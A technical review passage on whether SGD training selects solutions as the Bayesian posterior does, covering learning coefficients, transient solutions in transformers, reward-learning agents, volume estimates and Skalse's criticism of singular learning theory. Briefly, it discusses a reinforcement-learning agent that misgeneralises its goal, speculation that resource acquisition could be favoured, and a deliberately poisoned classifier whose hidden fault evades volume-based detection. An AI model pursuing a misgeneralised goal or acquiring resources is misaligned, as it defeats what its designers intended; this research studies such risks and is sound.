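In a dynamical transition α → β, a training run moves from near a critical point in phase α to near one in phase β. If the posterior also switches between these phases at some sample size n, that switch is the transition's Bayesian antecedent. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that "the dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents."

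The hypothesis goes in one direction only, since the posterior may make switches that training never makes, for instance because a high barrier separates the two regions. It is also fairly easy to satisfy. Training transitions lower the loss, so if the constants are equal, a posterior switch exists for every transition in which λ rises, and the hypothesis amounts to the claim that λ rises whenever SGD moves to a lower plateau. It doesn't specify when SGD will move or which of several lower plateaus it will reach.

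The order of the transitions allows a stricter test. If the constants are equal, each successive posterior switch reduces the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. The observed SGD sequences fit this pattern. For example, the loss falls by 0.0177 per unit increase in λ from the square with one positive bias to the pentagon, and by 0.0046 from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon.

Chen and colleagues observed eight different dynamical transitions and compared the free energies on either side of each. Their analysis suggests a Bayesian antecedent for six. The two inconclusive transitions both go from a square with three dead corners to a square with two. The number of positive biases falls from two to one in one case and from one to zero in the other. The predicted posterior switches for these two transitions occur at such small n that a slight change in λ or the constants could remove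 them, and the values of λ for these squares are estimates.

No SGD run made the posterior's switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, which Chen and colleagues suggest may have a low probability per step. Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. Both moves raise λ by 1.5, but the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.0206 and the 5⁺-gon by only 0.0069. The 5⁺-gon was also the least common of the three in the posterior at 1,000 examples, the size of the SGD training set, with only a small number of samples. Most samples were hexagons, followed by pentagons.

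This is consistent with the hypothesis, since the posterior puts more weight on the 5⁺-gon than on the pentagon at a larger n, but it shows that the solution the posterior favors next can differ from the one SGD reaches next. This is probably because the 5⁺-gon is closer to the pentagon. To get there, the network has to change one bias and shrink one arrow to zero, whereas to reach the hexagon it has to move all six arrows. A safety guarantee based on the assumption that SGD follows the posterior would have been wrong about the next solution here, even with the exact values of λ and the loss.

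### A general solution that later disappears

The order in which training reaches solutions matters for safety when an earlier solution generalises better than the one that replaces it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case in a transformer with 2.65 million parameters.

Every training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector t, called the task, plus noise of variance 0.125. Each sequence uses a single task from a fixed list of M vectors, where M is the task diversity. The transformer has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Carroll and colleagues trained on 24 settings, from M = 1 to M = 32,768 plus an unlimited supply of new tasks.

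There are two well-understood ways to make the predictions. Ridge regression assumes only that t came from a Gaussian distribution. If X contains the previous inputs and Y the previous answers, it estimates the task as

(XᵀX + 0.125·I)⁻¹·XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. This works equally well on tasks that were never in the training list. The specialised method instead averages the M listed tasks, weighting each by how well it explains the pairs so far. An extra squared error of 1 multiplies a task's weight by exp(−4), or about 0.02, so a few pairs usually identify the right task. This method has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but it does badly on tasks outside the list. The two methods differ most early in the sequence, because fewer than eight pairs can't determine eight unknown numbers without further assumptions.

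The trained networks fell into three groups. With M up to 128, they ended close to the specialised method. With M of 362 or more, they ended close to ridge regression, and at 182 and 256 they ended in between. From 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then abandoned it. Their error on new tasks fell and later rose again. The low point came later for larger M:

| Tasks in training list | Step with lowest error on new tasks |
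|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

Each run lasted 150,000 steps, so a developer who tested the M = 64 network only at the end of training would miss the solution that performed best on new tasks.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the posterior's trade-off between loss and λ. For small M, the specialised solution should have both lower loss and lower λ, so training reaches it directly. For intermediate M, it has lower loss but higher λ, so the posterior would concentrate on ridge regression at first and on the specialised solution later. For large M, the reduction in loss is small and the extra complexity is large, so ridge regression should last much longer.

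The measurements partly fit this explanation. The loss gap between the two methods shrinks as M grows. In networks that ended at the specialised solution, λ̂ rises with M at first and passes the value for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge solution begins to appear, though these estimates are plotted without listed values. Above M = 32, λ̂ levels off, although a network that stores more tasks should be more complex. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only approximate the specialised method. For large M, no network reached that method, so its λ̂ is unknown where it should be highest if the explanation is right.

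The estimates need caution. The sampler used nβ = 30, so each unit of λ̂ corresponds to an average excess loss of 0.033. A λ̂ of 10 would therefore mean an excess of 0.33, while noise alone gives a perfect predictor a loss of about 0.125. A posterior based on millions of examples would concentrate on far smaller excess losses. Some sampling chains had also not settled for the small-M networks, which supply the estimates for the specialised solution. The value for ridge regression comes from the network trained on unlimited tasks, and λ for the same weights could be different under the loss for a list of 64 tasks.

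Carroll and colleagues also tracked λ̂ during training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it rose sharply near the step where the network began to move away from ridge regression, as the trade-off predicts. For larger intermediate values, the rise was less pronounced or absent. In all the networks, λ̂ fell late in training, possibly because some internal weights collapsed to zero, as earlier work had found in a similar transformer. This fall could hide changes caused by the trade-off.

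### Where the trade-off stops working

For every finite M, the posterior must eventually prefer the specialised solution if the network can represent it. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no such switch. A rough calculation indicates the size of the discrepancy. Before seeing the first pair, ridge regression predicts zero, while the specialised method uses the average of all the tasks. With 362 tasks in eight dimensions, that average has an expected squared length of 8/362, so using it lowers the loss by about 0.0014 when averaged over 16 predictions. Storing the tasks takes 2,896 numbers, which would add about 1,450 to λ if each number counted for ½.

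With these figures, and ignoring constants, the posterior would switch to the specialised solution at about 17 million sequences. Each training step used 1,024 new sequences, so the switch would come after about 17,000 steps, but the network stayed near ridge regression for 150,000. The estimate omits the reduction in loss on later predictions, which would make the switch happen even earlier. The specialised solution's true λ could be much larger than this count, but it would have to exceed ridge regression's by more than 11,000 to delay the switch until the end of training.

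Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons. The network may be too small to represent the specialised method accurately enough, and smaller networks did stop specialising at slightly lower M. Training may have been too short, although the lowest error on new tasks at M = 362 came at step 28,300, long before the end. The late collapse of weights may have made further change difficult. Training may also not follow the posterior. They reach no firm conclusion and say the exact roles of loss and λ in training are still unknown.

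Differences in learning speed could also explain temporary solutions. Carroll and colleagues cite Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification problem, in which a network learns to use its context faster than it memorises the answers. Regularisation can then weaken its use of context and let memorisation take over. This explanation doesn't require comparing posterior volumes. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change λ while holding learning speeds fixed. The runs used Adam and a single random seed, so they don't show how often SGD would follow the same path.

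### The regret landscape

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the trade-off to agents that learn from rewards. The usual posterior doesn't apply directly because an agent's data depend on how it acts, whereas supervised learning has a fixed set of examples. The paper estimates regret, the shortfall in average reward, as Gₙ(w) and weights a policy with parameters w by φ(w)·exp(−n·Gₙ(w)).

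The n data points are trajectories, which are complete records of an episode. Earlier versions of the policy generated many of them. To estimate the regret of a new policy, the calculation multiplies each trajectory's regret by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This weighting makes the average correct even though another policy collected the data. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's actions.

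The theorem assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the best average reward from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent an optimal policy. A game with dice usually violates it, because a lucky episode can beat the best average. For local minima that are not optimal, the theorem also requires a version of relatively finite variance, which doesn't follow from the first assumption. The intermediate policies in the experiment are such minima, so the theorem covers the comparison between them only if this second condition also holds.

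In the experiment, a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. The reward is γ^(T−1) if the mouse reaches the cheese after T steps, where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the others it is in the top-left corner. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them.

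With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, agents typically passed through three policies. The paper estimates λ for 25 independently trained agents:

| Policy | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Goes directly to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

As in the toy model, regret fell quickly at each transition while λ̂ rose. This is the clearest example so far of the two moving in opposite steps, because the averages are far apart and cover many runs. The pattern looks more general than it is, because these values of α and γ were chosen to maximise the share of runs with two transitions. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped the corner policy.

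The timing also moved in the expected direction. In a formula fitted to the runs, the corner policy appears after about 740 updates when α = 0.6 and γ = 0.97, and after about 990 when γ = 0.98. A higher γ penalizes delay less, so leaving the random policy reduces regret by less, and the trade-off predicts a later switch. However, the theory doesn't predict the number of updates. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies regret by ten, which moves the predicted switch to a much smaller n. The likelihood fixes this scale in supervised learning, but nothing comparable fixes it for rewards.

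The λ̂ estimates also cover a very wide neighbourhood of each solution. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so a λ̂ of 328.7 means that the sampled policies had an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained one. The corner policy misses the cheese in about 70 per cent of the episodes where the cheese can be anywhere, which gives it a regret of about 0.37 under the rules of the game. The policies sampled around the cheese-seeking agent were therefore, on average, almost as bad as the corner policy. The estimates show that better policies are more sensitive to changes in their weights, but they provide little information about the volume of nearly optimal parameters in the theorem.

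The paper connects the corner policy to goal misgeneralisation, the failure in the coin game described earlier. In one run, an agent whose training stopped after 2,000 updates would have headed for the corner even if its designer wanted it to find cheese. Under the trade-off, the posterior can put more weight on such a policy when its lower λ makes up for its higher regret. More speculatively, the paper suggests that acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each of many environments, so the posterior might give it more weight.

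In every run, λ̂ also fell gradually late in the final phase, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The paper attributes this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same behaviour. If so, the fall is more direct evidence than the staircases of how SGD chooses between equally good solutions. Unfinished training is unlikely to explain the fall, because it makes λ̂ too low at first, so λ̂ would rise as training continued. But further training may have made the agent's action probabilities more extreme, so that the same change in weights altered its behaviour less. At such a wide tolerance, λ̂ would then fall even if λ stayed the same.

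## Comparing trained networks with posterior samples and with other optimisers

If SGD selects solutions as the posterior does, then over many training runs it should reach each solution about as often as that solution appears among posterior samples. On a small enough task, researchers can measure both frequencies without estimating λ or relying on a theory of training dynamics.

### A million runs on handwritten digits

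Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, treated two networks as the same solution if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even numbers from odd ones using 10,000 handwritten digits. It then labelled 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible solutions. The researchers trained the network a million times from random weights and stopped each run after the first epoch without a training error.

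Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process for the posterior and drew a million samples from it. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula gives their distribution once the training labels are known.

The same few tens of solutions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. Their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average solution has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. The agreement was broadly similar for images of clothing, film reviews and a small radar dataset, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD.

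SGD and posterior sampling agreed less closely in the tails. The solutions that both methods found made up 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples but 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs, which leaves about 400 posterior samples and about 23,000 SGD runs outside the shared set. These numbers would be about equal if the two distributions were identical, so SGD reaches solutions with very low posterior probability more often than posterior sampling does.

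SGD and the posterior agreed far less when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The shared solutions made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior samples but only 24.3 per cent of the SGD runs, and the test error was 13.4 per cent for SGD, compared with 5.8 per cent for the posterior. Agreement was also weaker with 1,000 training images than with 20,000.

The proposed explanation is that a solution with a far larger volume than its rivals can probably be reached from far more starting points, whatever the optimiser. When the volumes are similar, other features of training can determine which solution it finds. The result is therefore less useful for predicting whether training will find an intended solution or a harmful one of similar volume.

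The experiment tests the posterior's preference for volume but not the role of λ. A small change in the weights usually leaves every predicted label the same, so each solution fills a region of positive volume even at zero training error. If the loss is the fraction of examples misclassified, λ is zero for all of these solutions, and they differ only in the constant c in the volume law.

The Gaussian process is another weak point, since it is exact only at infinite width. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it describes untrained networks of ordinary width well, but they also cite a study that sampled finite Bayesian networks directly and found larger differences from SGD. In their own tests, gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an infinitely wide network missed solutions that about a third of the SGD runs reached.

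### Random weights that happen to fit

Guess and Check samples finite networks without that approximation. It draws random weights and keeps only the networks that label every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues, who named the method, reported that these networks generalised much like those trained by SGD. Their volume hypothesis is that, among weights with low training loss, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly.

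Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise one reason why Guess and Check can generalise. If a random draw gives the target function with probability p, the method needs about 1/p draws, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p candidates. A standard bound for finite sets of candidates then limits the error on new examples to roughly log(1/p)/n, where n is the number of training examples. If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, the limit is about 1.4 per cent. The argument requires the architecture to make the target function reasonably common among random networks.

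Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the initialisation used in Chiang and colleagues' comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used SGD and Guess and Check to produce 2,000 networks each, all of which correctly classified the same 16 training images of 0s and 7s. When initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check's hardly changed.

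The larger initial weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, large outputs make the loss and its gradient tiny, so SGD almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to the images. Guess and Check depends only on the predicted labels, which don't change when all the weights in a layer grow by the same factor. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, and the further training almost always raised test accuracy.

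They then varied the networks' width and depth. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy, but left the accuracy of Guess and Check, and its chance of finding a fit, almost unchanged. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Making the networks deeper lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it the same, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a related result for matrix factorisation, where the volume hypothesis fails if width is large relative to depth and holds if depth is large relative to width.

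These experiments used at most 32 training images. A function that labels images at random fits 16 of them once in 65,536 attempts and 32 of them once in about four billion, so Guess and Check becomes impractical as the training set grows.

Studies with other sampling methods came to the opposite conclusion. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated the typical test accuracy of all networks at a given training loss. Networks trained with Adam were much less accurate than the typical network in every case. According to Pakman and colleagues, later work by Yang and colleagues on larger datasets found that typical networks were often at least as accurate as networks trained with highly optimised SGD, though in one example this advantage disappeared for wide networks.

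Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. In networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, they estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used Wang–Landau sampling, which walks randomly through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running count for each combination and raises that count at every visit. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower count, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the old combination's count divided by the new one's. This pushes the walk towards rare combinations until it visits all combinations about equally often, and the counts are then proportional to the number of settings that give each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

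The table gives the advantage of mini-batch training over the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image, in percentage points.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
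| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images. It grew slightly in three of the six cases between 300 and 600 images, but by less than the typical spread between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This fits the closer agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with larger training sets.

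Part of the trend is arithmetical, because the gap in accuracy can only be small when both methods are close to 100 per cent. With 30 images of digits, typical base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained on the full dataset at each step, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The training method was also a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, so the results may not carry over to plain SGD on ordinary networks.

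Equal accuracy is also a weaker finding than equal frequencies, because two methods can produce networks that have the same average accuracy but misclassify different images.

### The probability of drawing a language model

The probability of reaching a trained network's solution by random sampling can be estimated from that one network, without training a language model a million times, which would be infeasible. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, take the region around the trained weights in which the network's output probabilities stay almost the same (an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01) and estimate the chance that a random initialisation would fall in it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, their estimate was one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

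To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the trained weights and measure the distance r to the edge of the region in each. With d parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rᵈ. A few directions with very large r dominate this average, and a random sample almost never includes them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that straight lines reach only part of a region with an irregular shape. The simple estimate is therefore nearly always too low, by millions of orders of magnitude according to Scherlis and Belrose. They raised the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, but say it is still unclear how close the result is to the true value.

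The figure for Pythia is about 39 bits per parameter. A standard number format uses only 32 bits per parameter, so the real probability is probably higher, unless many trained weights are far larger than typical initial ones.

Over a wide range of tolerances, the estimated volume shrank with an exponent of about d/2, the value for a regular model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this happened because they compared outputs instead of losses, or because the Gaussian initialisation limits how much flat directions can contribute. The sampling method could also produce this exponent. For the loss w₁² with w₂ free, λ is 1/2. But along almost any straight line from the minimum, the distance to the edge of the low-loss region shrinks as √ε. The volume estimate uses the square of this distance, so its exponent is 1. Only directions very close to the w₂ axis would correct the estimate, and in millions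 of dimensions a sample would miss the equivalent directions. The result is therefore weak evidence against the much lower values of λ that other researchers have estimated.

Comparisons of estimated volume between two networks may be more reliable than the absolute estimates. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters in the usual way and "poisoned" a second one by adding a training term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training images and behaved alike on them, but the poisoned one had a smaller estimated volume, even when measured using only those images.

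The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps. This limits the use of low volume as a warning sign for developers looking for hidden faults. The example also shows that a modest change to the training objective can lead an optimiser to a solution with less volume.

None of this measures how often SGD reaches a solution. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They favour a weaker claim, that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's share of the initial distribution. To test this claim, they suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour.

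### Natural gradient descent and other optimisers

The posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on the optimiser. If two optimisers reach different kinds of solution from the same starting distribution, at most one of them can match the posterior.

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD), which replaces the step −ηg with −ηF⁻¹g. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the network's output distribution. NGD therefore takes larger steps in directions that barely affect the output. At a singular point F has no inverse, so in practice NGD adds κI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to F. The method approaches SGD as κ grows.

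They trained fully connected networks of various widths, with one or two hidden layers, and a small convolutional network, all on images of digits and clothing. The estimated learning coefficient λ̂ and the sum of the curvatures of the loss were both consistently higher for NGD. They plot these differences but don't list their sizes, and the only statistic they print is a "t-value" of 1.9⁻³¹, which is presumably a misprint.

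Two further experiments suggest that NGD itself caused the difference. In the first, reducing κ, which makes the method less like SGD, raised λ̂. In the second, a network was trained with SGD until λ̂ settled, and training then continued from the same weights with either NGD or SGD. λ̂ often rose under NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold instead of switching to NGD did not raise λ̂, so larger steps alone don't explain the effect.

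Saghir and colleagues don't say whether the networks they compared had the same training loss. If SGD had trained less completely than NGD, that alone would have lowered its λ̂. The learning-rate test partly addresses this problem, since SGD's loss fell sharply in that test and λ̂ still did not rise. The higher curvature of NGD's solutions is a second problem, because the sampler's pull towards the trained weights gives a steeper solution a higher λ̂ even if its exact λ is the same. The experiments show that NGD reaches sharper solutions, but it is less certain that these have a higher λ.

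Scherlis and Belrose offer a reason to expect such a difference. NGD roughly follows the gradient in function space instead of parameter space, so it benefits less from simple functions filling more of parameter space. They suggest that Adam and similar optimisers also partly follow the function-space gradient, which would explain why these optimisers often generalise worse than SGD.

The evidence on Adam is mixed. Mingard and colleagues found that its solutions correlated well with the posterior. When they compared optimisers, Adam and Adagrad gave very similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. In the tests on digits in *Almost Bayesian*, Adam reached a lower λ̂ than SGD, but also lower accuracy.

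Batch size and learning rate also affect which solutions training finds. When Mingard and colleagues used Adam with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 to 512 images raised the average test error from 1.13 to 2.20 to 2.67 per cent. Multiplying the learning rate by four lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 per cent and made the frequencies of the most common solutions almost match those for batches of 128. This agrees with the lower λ̂ that Lau and colleagues found in image classifiers trained with smaller batches and higher learning rates. With squared error, however, larger batches gave better results, so no simple rule about gradient noise holds for both losses.

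*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) compared SGD with Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. In a simple image classifier and a linear network, SGD found wider minima than either Langevin dynamics or gradient descent without noise. In some cases, SGD may therefore favour volume more strongly than the posterior does, which could help generalisation.

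### Rare outcomes

Developers can usually discover a failure that occurs in a tenth of training runs, or on a tenth of inputs, and change the training. They need a guarantee against the remaining failures, which occur in few runs or only on inputs that nobody tried.

Mingard and colleagues had a formula for approximating the posterior probability of any labelling they chose, including rare ones with many errors. They found that this probability fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. No such formula exists for SGD, and they write that they "can only conjecture" that its probabilities fall in the same way.

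Counting how often SGD reaches each solution can't settle whether it matches the posterior. If a harmful solution has a posterior probability of 10⁻¹² and SGD reaches it once in ten million runs, SGD produces it 100,000 times as often as the posterior, but a sample of a million runs would probably not contain it. More detailed comparisons are even harder, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs required. With 200 images instead of 100, a million runs would become a trillion, which at one second each would take about 32,000 years on one machine. Developers of large models often have only one full training run to examine.

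Even good agreement on common solutions gives only a weak bound on the probability of rare ones. If a set of harmful solutions has posterior probability p, the probability that SGD produces one of them is at most p plus the largest difference between the SGD and posterior probabilities of any set of solutions. In the main experiment on digits, the shared solutions alone give a difference of about 2.3 percentage points, so this argument could not give a bound below about 2.3 per cent even if p were zero. With the partly randomised labels, the difference was 75 points.

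Failures on untested inputs could be common among runs. Mingard and colleagues count networks as the same solution if they agree on 100 test images, so within one solution SGD and the posterior could favour networks that behave differently on other inputs. In the coin game, every run could produce an agent that simply moves right, even if the posterior gave most of its weight to agents that seek the coin. If the test levels all had the coin in its usual place, this kind of comparison could still show perfect agreement between SGD and the posterior.

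## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple or intended function

A proof that SGD matches the posterior would not show whether the posterior favours simple or intended functions. A solution has a low λ if many nearby parameters fit the data almost as well. Its function is simple if it has a short description, and intended if it does what the designers wanted, including on inputs unlike the training data. Of these three properties, the theorems on the posterior concern only low λ, so any conclusion about simplicity or intention needs further assumptions.

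### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points should predict new points badly, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 handwritten digits predicts new digits well. Both models can express many functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so the difference must come from inductive bias. A commenter replied that the contrast is less sharp than this, because polynomial fits often improve as they grow past the size needed to fit the data exactly.

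For a Bayesian learner, that bias comes from the prior and from the parameter–function map, which determines the function each parameter setting computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of maps, good and bad, so Skalse concludes that they can't explain what is special about the maps of neural networks. He adds that with unlimited data there is little left to explain, because classical statistics already guarantees that any reasonably well-behaved learner will generalise.

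His example is a learner with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. He reversed the order of the parameters after a commenter pointed out that he had them the wrong way round, which gives

f(x) = θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄θ₅ + θ₆θ₇θ₈θ₉·x + θ₁₀θ₁₁θ₁₂·x² + θ₁₃θ₁₄·x³ + θ₁₅·x⁴.

In Skalse's example, the only training data point is f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Most people would guess the constant, but Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. The learner would then favor x⁴, the more complex function.

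### Calculating λ for the polynomials

With Gaussian noise, the loss is a squared error, so if every example has x = 1, it is proportional to (f(1) − 1)², where f(1) is the sum of the five coefficients. At any exact fit, at least one coefficient is nonzero, so changing one of its factors changes the sum at a steady rate. The loss therefore rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other 14. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every exact fit, so λ is the same for x⁴ and the constant.

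The result is different if the inputs take at least five distinct values, because the data then determine all five coefficients. The loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so their contributions to λ add. A coefficient whose correct value isn't zero contributes 1/2. A coefficient whose correct value is zero gives a loss such as θ₁₃²θ₁₄², which also has λ = 1/2, as the cross did. All of these polynomials therefore have λ = 5/2.

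The multiplicity m, however, differs between the functions. A product of r parameters that should equal zero has multiplicity r at the point where all of them are zero, and each such product adds r − 1 to the total. The total starts at 1, so m is 7 for the constant function, 8 for x, 9 for x², 10 for x³ and 11 for x⁴. A higher m means more near-optimal volume, so the learner favours x⁴, but through the smaller log log n term.

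The size of the preference depends on the prior and the tolerance. If each parameter is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, parameters whose five coefficients are all within 0.1 of those of x⁴ are about 17 times as common as parameters equally close to the constant function. At a tolerance of 0.01, the ratio is about 51. One example that both functions fit would hardly change these odds. Skalse is therefore right about which function this learner prefers, but his explanation in terms of λ is wrong.

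A smaller model supports his general point with λ itself. Let f(x) = a³ + b·x⁴, with inputs varied enough to determine both coefficients. At the constant function 1, the loss rises quadratically as either a or b changes, so λ = 1. At x⁴, a is zero and the loss rises as a⁶ in that direction, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The more complex function has the lower λ because the model writes the constant term as a³. If the constant term were a instead, both functions would have λ = 1.

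### What the replies answer

In his reply, Murfet separates two versions of the generalisation puzzle. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-data limit, the gap between the posterior and SGD, and technical conditions such as relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the tasks people give them. Murfet says the theory has no deep answer to this, and that any answer would need a nontrivial fact about neural networks. Skalse responded that this was exactly his criticism.

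Murfet does claim that the theory reduces the second problem to a more specific one. If a learner draws a single network from the posterior, its expected error on new examples is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from Watanabe's theory. The problem is then to explain why these three quantities are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction isn't trivial, but thought that studying the parameter–function map was more promising.

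Foré objected to Skalse's statement that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". He pointed out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. The calculations above confirm this, since replacing a with a³ changed λ. But the theorems take λ as given and don't establish which functions have a low λ in a neural network, so Foré's reply corrects Skalse's wording without answering his main objection.

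Other replies called the polynomial example pathological. One commenter argued that its symmetries are all of the uninteresting kind, the same everywhere in parameter space. That claim fits the finding that λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, but it isn't quite correct, because m varies.

The same commenter gave a more persuasive example from networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves more parameters free. Another commenter argued similarly that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit that can vary in several ways without affecting the output. Kurumadani's low bound for three tanh units that should output zero shows how large this effect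 can be.

These examples give a reason to expect low λ and simple functions to go together in networks. Skalse agreed that they almost certainly do and that his own example was pathological, but he denied that the theorems establish the link. Predicting good generalisation from the width argument also requires the empirical assumption that small networks describe the world well.

Skalse's own explanation leaves a similar gap. He proposes that a network with random weights computes a function f with a probability of about 2^(−K(f)), where K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. He adds that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the training data, an idea he tested experimentally with Mingard and colleagues.

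One commenter pointed out that only half of this holds for general reasons. If a function takes up a fraction 2^(−b) of parameter space, about b bits are enough to specify it once the map from parameters to functions is known. A function with high Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't take up much of the space under any simple map, including the one for polynomials. But a simple function may also take up very little space, so explaining why networks give many useful simple functions a large volume requires facts about their architecture.

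### λ as a description length

The minimum description length principle, an older idea from statistics, is to choose the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends this principle to singular models.

In their scheme, a sender and a receiver both know the network's architecture. The sender transmits a code for one probability distribution that the network can represent, then uses that distribution to encode n examples. A more precise choice of distribution costs more bits but shortens the encoding of the data. The best precision is a tolerance of about 1/n. The length of the code for a distribution is

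log(total parameter volume / volume of parameters within the tolerance).

By the volume law, this is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n plus a bounded term. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the whole message is longer by the same amount than the ideal encoding, which uses the true distribution. With 10,000 examples, the leading term is about 664 bits for a model with λ = 50, compared with about 6,640 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters.

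The theorem assumes independent examples, a finite set of possible outcomes and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. It also assumes that every probability stays above some fixed positive number and that the usual conditions of compactness, analyticity and relatively finite variance hold. Urdshals and colleagues call the finite set of outcomes a convenience that further work could remove. They consider the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although they suggest treating each full context window as one example. They also say the framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, which is when developers do much of their safety training.

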